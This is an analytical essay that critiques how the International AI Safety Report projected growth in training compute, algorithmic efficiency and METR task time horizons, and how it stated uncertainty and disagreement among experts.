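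A lack of money does not explain the small runs. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a short analysis for Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times the $433 million spent in 2023. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour and the chip runs at 40% of its top speed, a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would cost about $2.8 billion, or 7% of a year's spending at that rate. The run would also need almost 580,000 of the chips for 100 days, which is a harder requirement to meet. But the comparison suggests that Anthropic chose to use most of its compute for other work, such as serving customers or research, instead of one very large training run.

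The projected growth did occur at Anthropic, but in its total spending on compute. Total spending matters for electricity demand, but most laws that use a compute threshold apply it to single models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses most of the year's Claude models, though an official who expected the largest models to be trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP by now would have thought it low enough to catch every leading model easily. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, and that McCandlish wants regulators to look at capabilities and the pace of AI research as well.

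### Errors in the trend and errors in measurement

A projection like this can be wrong because growth slows, or because someone mismeasured the compute used by the models at either end of the trend. Kaplan's statement is evidence of mismeasurement. If outsiders had overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the growth rate would be unaffected, because the factor would cancel out. But the errors are probably larger for recent models, because their developers disclose less. If six years of estimates show growth of 4x a year, but the last model used only a quarter of the compute estimated, the true rate would be 3.2x a year, without any actual slowdown.

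The starting point is also uncertain, which makes a hundredfold increase a very loose target. If the estimate for GPT-4 is off by the factor of five that Bengio allows for, the target could be anywhere from 4 × 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. Grok 4 reached the low end a year and a half early, but the high end is still far away.

The unit of compute has also become less clear. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time can produce two different totals. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next run fell from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, partly because he switched from counting 8-bit operations to counting 16-bit ones. Bengio's reports do not specify a number format for any of the projections.

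Measurement errors probably account for part of the shortfall, but not all. Anthropic's figure comes from the company itself, which knows how much compute it used, and a ceiling of 10^26 is so far below the target that even a fivefold error would not close the gap. The pattern of ever larger runs has clearly weakened for Anthropic's typical models, as developers have found other ways to improve them, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether it has weakened for the industry's largest models.

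The efficiency projections seem to have missed in the opposite direction, by being too low. Epoch AI's newer estimate of algorithmic progress, about sixfold a year, would give a gain of 216 times over three years, not 27. The 2025 edition's two projections together imply that the best models of late 2026 would be equivalent to ones trained with 2,700 times the compute of 2023's largest, using 2023's methods. A model with only ten times the compute and methods 216 times as efficient would be equivalent to 2,160 times the compute. The 2025 edition's projections could therefore be wrong about both inputs and nearly right about their product. This match depends on a recent estimate that also reflects improvements made after pre-training, so it may be partly luck. But Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

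### What the condition excuses

The International AI Safety Report begins each projection with "if recent trends continue". Strictly, smaller training runs than projected would not refute it, because they would only show that the trends did not continue. It is fair for the condition to exclude events that no trend line could include, such as Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run, or a possible new law or fall in investment.

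The condition was also a reasonable choice. Compute had grown at around 4x a year for over a decade, and Epoch AI had looked for physical obstacles to further growth and found none that would clearly limit it before 2030. Six months after the 2025 edition came out, the largest known model was exactly on the trend line.

Making the projection conditional on the trends continuing does not excuse mistakes that would remain even if they continued perfectly. The two baselines would still differ by a factor of 2.5, three years of growth at 4x a year would still be 64x, and GPT-4's compute would still be uncertain by a factor of five. Governments also can't learn from the condition how likely it is to hold. Bengio calls the growth "likely feasible", meaning that developers could probably achieve it, but gives no probability that they will. Readers who want to plan will treat the only number given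 as the forecast. He could have helped them by adding a second, such as 27-fold growth by the end of 2026 if the rate fell to 3x a year.

Later editions can also check whether the condition holds. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that developments since the previous report have been largely consistent with the rapid progress it outlined, and they cite hundreds of billions of dollars in new data-centre investment as a sign of commitment to scaling. This investment shows that developers expect to need far more compute, but they may not use it for larger training runs. Comparing the largest known training run with the size the trend predicted for that month would have been a better check. For Grok 4, the comparison would have supported the trend, and repeating it in the next edition would show whether the trend has broken since.

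## Reporting how long a task AI agents can complete

Governments care about bigger training runs and better methods because of what the resulting models can do. The later reports measure those capabilities mainly with METR's time horizon. METR introduced it in March 2025, two months after the first full edition was published, so that edition relied on two older METR results.

### What METR had measured by the end of 2024

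Bengio reports that in one evaluation, agents built on GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 40% of 77 tasks, about the same share as people who had 30 minutes for each. The tasks ranged from exploiting a basic weakness in a website to training machine learning models.

The comparison does not show that agents could do half-hour tasks. A person with a 30-minute limit will fail almost every task that needs an hour, while an agent might complete some of those and fail a few five-minute ones. The percentage also depends on the mix of tasks. If METR had added 20 easy ones, people and agents would both have scored higher without being any more capable.

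In the same evaluation, o1 made some progress on two of seven harder tasks that METR had designed to resemble AI research, but did not fully complete either. The seven tasks were probably an early version of RE-Bench, the benchmark used for the edition's other METR result.

Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench in November 2024. It has seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip or repairing a damaged language model. Each problem comes with a weak starting solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution, which scores 1. The researchers collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The experts improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%.

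AI agents then worked on the same problems under several time budgets. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents could try solutions more than ten times faster than people, but they gained less from extra time. A budget could be split into several attempts, with only the best one counted, so "eight hours" for an agent might mean sixteen half-hour attempts.

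### Mistaking a time limit for a task length

In a chart caption, Bengio correctly describes this result as a comparison under different time limits. But in the text he writes that agents beat humans "on tasks shorter than eight hours but fell behind on longer ones". RE-Bench gave experts and agents the same seven problems throughout and changed only the time limit.

The text implies that agents could already beat experts at research engineering tasks lasting up to a full working day. On METR's later measure, the best agents of 2024 had a 50% time horizon of under an hour.

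Bengio and colleagues repeat the mistake in the 2026 edition, writing that agents perform better than humans at "two-hour tasks" but have lower success rates at "eight-hour tasks". The researchers had reported scores, not success rates, and the hours were again time limits. In the same section, Bengio and colleagues use METR's time horizon, which is given in hours of task length, so readers cannot tell that the two sets of hours mean different things.

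The result was also going out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the 2026 edition. On four RE-Bench problems, 86% to 100% of the model's attempts matched the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours, according to METR (2026).

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures the length of 170 tasks by how long they take people. The shortest 66 take between one and 30 seconds. One of them is to pick the shell script out of four file names. Most of the others come from a collection called HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours. One that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, all count as eight-hour tasks.

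To find these times, METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For the 21 tasks without timings, METR used its researchers' estimates.

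Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where P is the probability of success, t is the task's length, and h is the 50% horizon.

GPT-5 makes a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, quotes METR's results for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. So h is 137 minutes. For 80% success, (t/h)^β has to equal one quarter, which gives

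β = ln 4 / ln (137/25) ≈ 0.81

With these two numbers, the curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at 98% of one-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so an AI agent may complete some of them every time and fail others every time. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The page doesn't give horizons for 99% success, which many employers would want to know. METR explains that measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For GPT-5, the fitted curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute.

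Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate it grows 3.4x a year, with an interval of 2.9x to 4.6x.

The first and last models give a rough check on the fitted rate. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days, which averages one doubling every 193 days. This is slightly faster than the fitted rate because o3 is above the fitted line.

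Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the doubling rate than in any single model's horizon. If METR's tasks happened to be easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, and the doubling rate would hardly change.

They also extended the trend line to a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. Their central estimate for reaching it at 50% success is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval covers only noise in the data, and most of their uncertainty is about whether the trend will change and whether the tasks resemble real work. If progress followed only the trend of 2024 and 2025, the date could be in 2027.

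### What the Safety Reports printed

| | First Key Update, October 2025 | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | Mainly 80% |
| Best agents | Over 2 hours | About 30 minutes (25 in one passage); just over 2 hours at 50% |
| A year earlier | 18 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Doubling time | None | About seven months |
| Uncertainty interval | None | None |
| Projection | None | Several hours by 2027, several days by 2030 |

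In the First Key Update, Bengio gives no doubling time, but his two figures imply one. Going from 18 minutes to more than two hours in a year takes at least 2.7 doublings, so the horizon doubled every four and a half months or faster. Less than four months later, Bengio and colleagues put the doubling time at seven months. The two rates differ because the first covers one year and the second covers six, but neither report explains this, so anyone who compared them would think that progress had slowed sharply.

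Changing from 50% to 80% was an improvement because few people would hand work to an agent that fails half the time. Bengio and colleagues add that even 80% is probably too low for many professional uses. But in the edition's opening list of key developments, they omit the success rate and write that agents can "reliably complete" some half-hour tasks, though most readers would not call an agent reliable if it failed one time in five.

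The 25-minute figure matches GPT-5, released in August 2025. The 30-minute figure may be that number rounded up, or it may come from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR added to its results on 19 November. That model's 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was almost three hours, so "just over two hours" was already slightly out of date by the report's evidence cutoff.

The projections extend the seven-month trend from about half an hour at the end of 2025. The table does the same with the published interval, which the edition leaves out.

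| Doubling time | End of 2027 | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 days | 4 hours | 34 hours | 98 hours |
| 207 days | 6 hours | 67 hours | 226 hours |
| 166 days | 11 hours | 223 hours | 1,024 hours |

"Several hours by 2027" is a fair summary of the first column. As with the projections for compute, "by 2030" can mean the start or the end of that year. "Several days by 2030" fits the start, when the central rate gives about eight working days. By the end of the year, the central rate gives 28, more than three times as many, with an interval of 12 to 128.

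### Whose time, and what kind of task?

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR agrees that a two-hour horizon on these tasks does not mean that an agent can do any two-hour job. Its researchers found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different in length. They expect horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

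The Safety Reports convey this objection well. In the First Key Update, Bengio says that agents seem to be improving at similar rates in self-driving and in using a computer by looking at the screen, but that they perform worse in these areas and the evidence is weaker. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that projections for other fields are scarce, and they limit their own to "well-scoped" software tasks.

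A related objection is that the tasks are too tidy, since each is self-contained and a program can score the result. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, works best on tasks of this kind. Developers may therefore be improving their models fastest at the kind of work that METR measures.

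Kwa and colleagues tested for this by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

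Bengio and colleagues (2026) warn that METR's tasks may overstate progress because they leave out resource constraints, incomplete information and coordination among several agents. This is a good warning, but they should have added that the trend looked similar on the messier tasks, which is METR's best reply and supports their own projection.

The International AI Safety Report refers to "human experts" and "a human programmer" without explaining that the people METR timed were new to each task. In a small experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a newcomer half an hour would take someone who knows the code between two and six minutes.

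METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. A ministry estimating which jobs are exposed to AI would need to know this, because people who already know their jobs do most paid work. The International AI Safety Report could have included this in one sentence in section 1.3.

### Few long tasks

The original 170 tasks included only 14 that take eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six that take between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and argues that a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests.

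METR replied in part by adding tasks. On 29 January 2026 it released a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more (METR, 2026). But it had timed humans on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

A few tasks can still change a result a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench problems in the new version. When METR left out the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them. METR suspects that the model is simply good at optimisation problems and that the drop shows how noisy the measurement is.

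Neither Safety Report mentions how few long tasks there were. The omission matters less for the 80% horizon of half an hour, since METR had many more tasks of about that length. It matters a great deal for the projections that reach several days, because no task in the set takes longer than 30 hours.

### The choice of curve

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. A few such failures can flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the best models' 50% horizons and shortens their 80% horizons. METR tried about ten other methods. Reasonable alternatives made recent models' 50% horizons up to 35% shorter and their 80% horizons up to twice as long. The 80% horizon, which Bengio and colleagues use as the cautious figure, may therefore be too low.

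The model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* gives another reason to suspect this. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The agent's 80% horizon would then be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's was only 18%. Some of that gap may come from the logistic curve rather than the agent.

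The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks that look longest are often shorter than recorded. Correcting for this might shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

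Other corrections lengthen the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people who tried a task and failed, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which supports the view of Kwa and colleagues that the slope of the trend is more trustworthy than the horizon lengths.

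A constant doubling time is only meaningful, however, if each doubling is about equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this by estimating from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming that each doubling of that time adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

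This weakens the 2026 edition's main example of progress, because most of the gain from under ten minutes to half an hour lies in that flat region. It also makes the projection from half an hour to several hours seem less reliable than a straight line suggests. Nguyen and Fithian published in October 2026, too late for the edition to account for the flat region, but the wide intervals around METR's estimates were already public when it was written.

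METR's general answer to these criticisms is that most reasonable changes to the method keep the horizons within its published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more. This is a fair defence of METR, which prints the intervals next to its estimates, but the Safety Reports gave policymakers the estimates without the intervals. For GPT-5, the interval on the original tasks ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

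### The trend after the 2026 edition

Time Horizon 1.1 came out five days before the 2026 edition, too late to be used in it. It left the long-run rate unchanged but made recent progress look faster.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth a year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
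| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

METR reused its old results for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them, so the first row is less reassuring than it looks. Some of the faster growth since 2023 comes from the change of tasks. The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

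*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new version, puts growth at about 10x a year, up from 3.3x. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

The 2026 edition's seven-month doubling time therefore accurately summarized the trend over six years, but recent doublings had been quicker even on the original tasks. Kwa and colleagues had already written that the trend might have accelerated since 2024, though they had little confidence in a rate based on seven models. The long-run rate was a defensible choice for the main projection, but the edition should have shown the faster one beside it. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows from half an hour at the end of 2025 to 24 hours by the end of 2027, compared with six hours at the long-run rate.

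The next results were well above the slower line. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, while the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). On 3 March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

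The model's 80% horizon, the measure used in the 2026 edition's projection, was a little over an hour. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from half an hour in November 2025 to an hour in about June 2026, so the agents were about four months ahead of the projection. The change of tasks may explain part of that lead.

By then METR was running out of tasks that the best agents could not do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new task set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

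METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and presents new evidence on how well public models do the kinds of work involved in AI research. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

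The original graph showed a doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America states that it showed one every four months, which is close to the doubling time since 2023 in version 1.1. A journalist can easily confuse the two figures, and so can an official who reads the First Key Update alongside the 2026 edition.

Sayash Kapoor, who helped write both full editions of the Safety Report, called METR's move towards more creative tests a welcome change and said much more work is needed. The new results also make the 2026 projection harder to apply. Agents may well complete several-day software tasks with checkable results before 2030. But a ministry that wants to know when agents could run a research project will need separate evidence on their judgement, which METR has only begun to collect.

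## Stating uncertainty and disagreement among experts

The International AI Safety Report gives figures for the growth of compute, data and task length, but not for how fast AI as a whole will become more capable. The interim report says that different experts support the possibility of capabilities advancing "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", and that "no agreed methodology exists" for predicting the pace. The January 2025 edition repeats this wording, and the 2026 edition revises it.

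### Three speeds without definitions

None of the three speeds is defined. "Rapidly" could mean the pace of the previous five years or something faster, and the only period Bengio mentions is the "near future". Any outcome would fit unless AI stopped improving or got worse. "Support the possibility" is also weak wording, since even an expert who puts the chance of extremely rapid progress at 5% supports its possibility.

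The highlights at the front of the interim report are more informative, because readers learn that some experts have strong views, and in which direction. Bengio writes there that some experts think a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome, while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. The summary of the next edition omits this sentence.

In its place, Bengio makes a bolder claim: "Both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories." Different experts can of course hold different opinions, but the claim about evidence is harder to defend. If the three speeds cover every possibility, then

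P(slow) + P(rapid) + P(extremely rapid) = 1

Evidence that raises one of these probabilities must lower at least one of the others, so the evidence as a whole cannot favour all three. Bengio may mean that some findings favour one possibility and some another, in which case readers need to know which findings are stronger. Or he may mean only that the evidence doesn't rule any of them out, which is true but a much weaker claim. He leaned towards the fast end in his late note on o3, where he called its results evidence that the pace "may remain high or even accelerate".

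The formula discourages governments from planning for a single future, and it accurately reflects the lack of a reliable method. But a ministry with a limited budget cannot prepare equally for all three speeds.

The 2026 wording is better. Bengio and colleagues write that progress to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Readers can compare the other paths with "current rates", and each has a possible cause. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. Bengio and colleagues find "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely.

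### The dispute over scaling

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the rules for the first two reports, requires the writers to acknowledge "where and why" experts disagree. Bengio explains the "why" well by tracing disagreement about future progress to disagreement about what past progress meant.

Both sides accept that larger models trained on more data have scored steadily higher on broad tests. According to Bengio, some researchers conclude that the models have become meaningfully better at understanding and reasoning. They think the same kind of progress, with far more compute and perhaps "moderate conceptual innovations", could lead to AI that performs at a broadly human level or above on most cognitive tasks. The 2025 edition adds that scaling laws have held over million-fold to billion-fold increases in training compute,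 and that scale has overcome many limitations of early models such as GPT-1, which could rarely write a coherent paragraph.

The sceptics argue that deep learning, the method behind all these models, lacks parts of intelligence that more compute will not supply: causal reasoning, abstraction from a few examples, common sense, and flexible world models (internal pictures of how the world works that a system can use to make predictions). They suspect that high test scores partly reflect memorisation. One of Bengio's examples is a model that has read that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany but cannot always answer the question "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" In another, from the interim report, larger models were more likely to repeat the familiar ending of a common phrase when researchers asked for a new one. If the sceptics are right, major advances depend on breakthroughs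 that are rare and hard to predict.

Bengio says the two views may be compatible. One side allows for "moderate" new ideas and the other thinks "significant" ones are needed, but he gives no test for telling moderate from significant. OpenAI's o1, which learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, could count as either. An optimist can say that OpenAI had found something else to scale, the compute a model uses on each question, while a sceptic can say that this was the sort of new idea scaling had needed.

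### What the trends can and cannot settle

The trends in compute and data do not support either side, because they measure what developers put into a model. Scaling laws support the optimists more, but the best-known ones predict how accurately a model guesses the next word, which is only indirectly related to causal reasoning.

Benchmarks and time horizons are the most relevant evidence. On MATH, a set of problems ranging from primary-school to competition level, the best score rose from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% three years later. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months for six years. These results are strong evidence against the prediction that deep learning would stall early. Memorisation alone cannot easily explain them, since Bengio cites models that did well on mathematics problems whose solutions were not in their training data.

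However, a steady trend cannot show that there is no ceiling ahead. Suppose that the time horizon h follows an S-shaped curve towards a maximum L, with k as its initial growth rate:

growth rate = k × (1 − h/L)

When the time horizon h reaches a tenth of its limit L, growth has slowed by only 10%. METR's doubling time would have lengthened from 207 days to 230, still within its published interval of 166 to 240 days. Agents could therefore have come within a few doublings of a hard limit before anyone noticed a change in the trend. METR's later results, in which horizons grew faster, make a nearby limit less plausible for software tasks, but they are not evidence about kinds of work that METR did not measure.

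That limitation matters because the dispute has changed. In section 1.3 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say little about causal reasoning or world models and instead ask whether gains in reasoning will generalise beyond mathematics and programming, where most of the evidence comes from. This question is better because researchers can test it by trying the same models on legal or scientific problems. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains also suggests that "scaling or new ideas" was too simple a choice, since developers have used both.

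### Four scenarios for 2030

The 2026 edition includes four scenarios that the OECD developed with the report team. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) contains the full analysis.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but makes mistakes and needs a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960 |
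| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can handle longer tasks but has no robust ability to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that does many digital tasks that might take people a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

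The scenarios are far more useful than three adverbs because they describe what AI would be able to do. Readers can also compare the third scenario, "Progress continues", with METR's trend. If the 80% time horizon doubles every seven months from half an hour at the end of 2025, it reaches a working month of 167 hours around late November 2030. The scenario's name therefore fits the trend, at least for software. For other professional work, the scenario assumes that the gains generalise, which is the point in dispute.

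Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities. Some readers will assume the four are equally likely because their descriptions are similar in length. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, which it groups by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. The similarity between the two sets does not make either more credible, since slower progress, progress at the same pace and faster progress are the obvious categories to use.

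### What the expert surveys add

The 2026 edition gives probabilities for narrower questions, several of which come from the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Arvind Narayanan, a scaling sceptic who advised on all three Safety Reports, co-wrote the paper, so at least one prominent critic of extrapolating from trends thinks such forecasts are worth collecting.

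According to Bengio and colleagues, the experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. GPT-5 had scored about 25%. Bengio and colleagues call the problems "undergraduate-level", although according to their own technical supplement, about half need graduate-level knowledge and another quarter are research questions. They also report a median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the same panel expects AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030. Section 1.3 omits this forecast, which labour ministries would probably find more useful.

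The most informative numbers come from METR's pilot survey, which asked for the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace, which gives "accelerate" a definite meaning. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting many kinds of events. Readers learn more from these two figures than from a statement that experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues add that estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. They do not specify whose estimates, but they must mean the superforecasters', since the experts' median was already above 18%.

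Survey results can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress. It first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. A critic who posts as titotal pointed out the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The expert should answer 23%, even though they think there is no chance of rapid progress. The institute revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after the criticism. Section 1.3 of the Safety Report does not use the 23% figure.

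The panel's main advantage is that it can answer the same question more than once. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth wave, in which panellists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 for a second time and made predictions about METR's time horizon. A future edition of the Safety Report could use such data to show whether experts are changing their minds.

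### "Some experts" and the evidence gaps

The reports still describe most disagreement among experts without numbers. In the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that "some experts" doubt that scaling will be enough and "others" expect it to remain the key ingredient. The references identify a few people on each side, but a reader cannot tell whether experts are evenly split or a handful disagree with everyone else. In the introduction to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that "most experts" expect AI to continue to improve, but they cite no survey. The statement is almost certainly true, but "most" is a claim about numbers and needs a source.

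The 2026 edition also lists evidence gaps under a separate heading in each section. The section on future capabilities lists three. Researchers cannot reliably predict when a capability will appear, have little data on real-world constraints, and know little about how far AI could automate its own development. The lists are a clear improvement on the interim report, where readers have to find these gaps in the running text.

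The International AI Safety Report does not connect the gaps in evidence it lists to the claims they weaken. It lists as unknown whether energy, chips and capital can keep pace with AI development, a few pages after stating that exponential growth in compute is technically feasible until around 2030. It also gives two different projections for that growth. The key information says the compute used for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text says roughly 3,000-fold. The first figure equals three years of growth at 5x per year, and the second equals five. Neither has a range, so someone who reads only one won't know that the two differ by a factor of about 25.

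### Who can record a dissent

Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final draft, and any member who still disagrees may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Only the interim report has a page of differing views, which contains just two notes, both by Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He objected to the report's "excessively negative" tone because readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's impact on policymakers. Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025) reports that he stayed on the panel for the next edition and saw himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts.

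Neither note was about the trend evidence. The two full editions have no page of differing views and no dissenting footnote in section 1.3. So no government nominee has formally objected to a growth rate or projection in these sections.

This is weak evidence that the nominees agree. A nominee who expects progress to stall and one who expects it to explode can both accept the statement that progress could be slow or extremely rapid. The rules also give the right to dissent only to the panel, not to the writers and senior advisers, who include some of the people best able to challenge the trend evidence. Their disagreements are covered only by the standard disclaimer and, in the first two reports, a statement that the contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", so readers do not learn who disagreed with what.

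### How climate scientists do it

The UK government announced in 2024 that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the report's principles. Bengio and his writers did not adopt the IPCC's vocabulary for uncertainty, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out. The vocabulary has two parts. Confidence, from "very low" to "very high", reflects how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood terms each stand for a range of probabilities:

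| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Bengio also uses "likely", but without a definition. In the 2025 edition, a 10,000-fold increase in training compute is "likely feasible", there is "likely enough" data, and developers can "likely" overcome the problems with chips. On the IPCC's scale, each of these would mean a probability of at least 66%. Epoch AI's study considered four separate limits on a training run of that size. If each had a 66% chance of leaving enough room, and the four were independent, the chance that none would prevent the run would be

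0.66⁴ ≈ 0.19

For the whole run to be "likely" feasible, each limit would need about a 90% chance of leaving enough room. A richer developer could ease several limits at once, so they are not independent and 19% is too pessimistic. But with a defined scale, the writers would have had to think about how the four risks combine.

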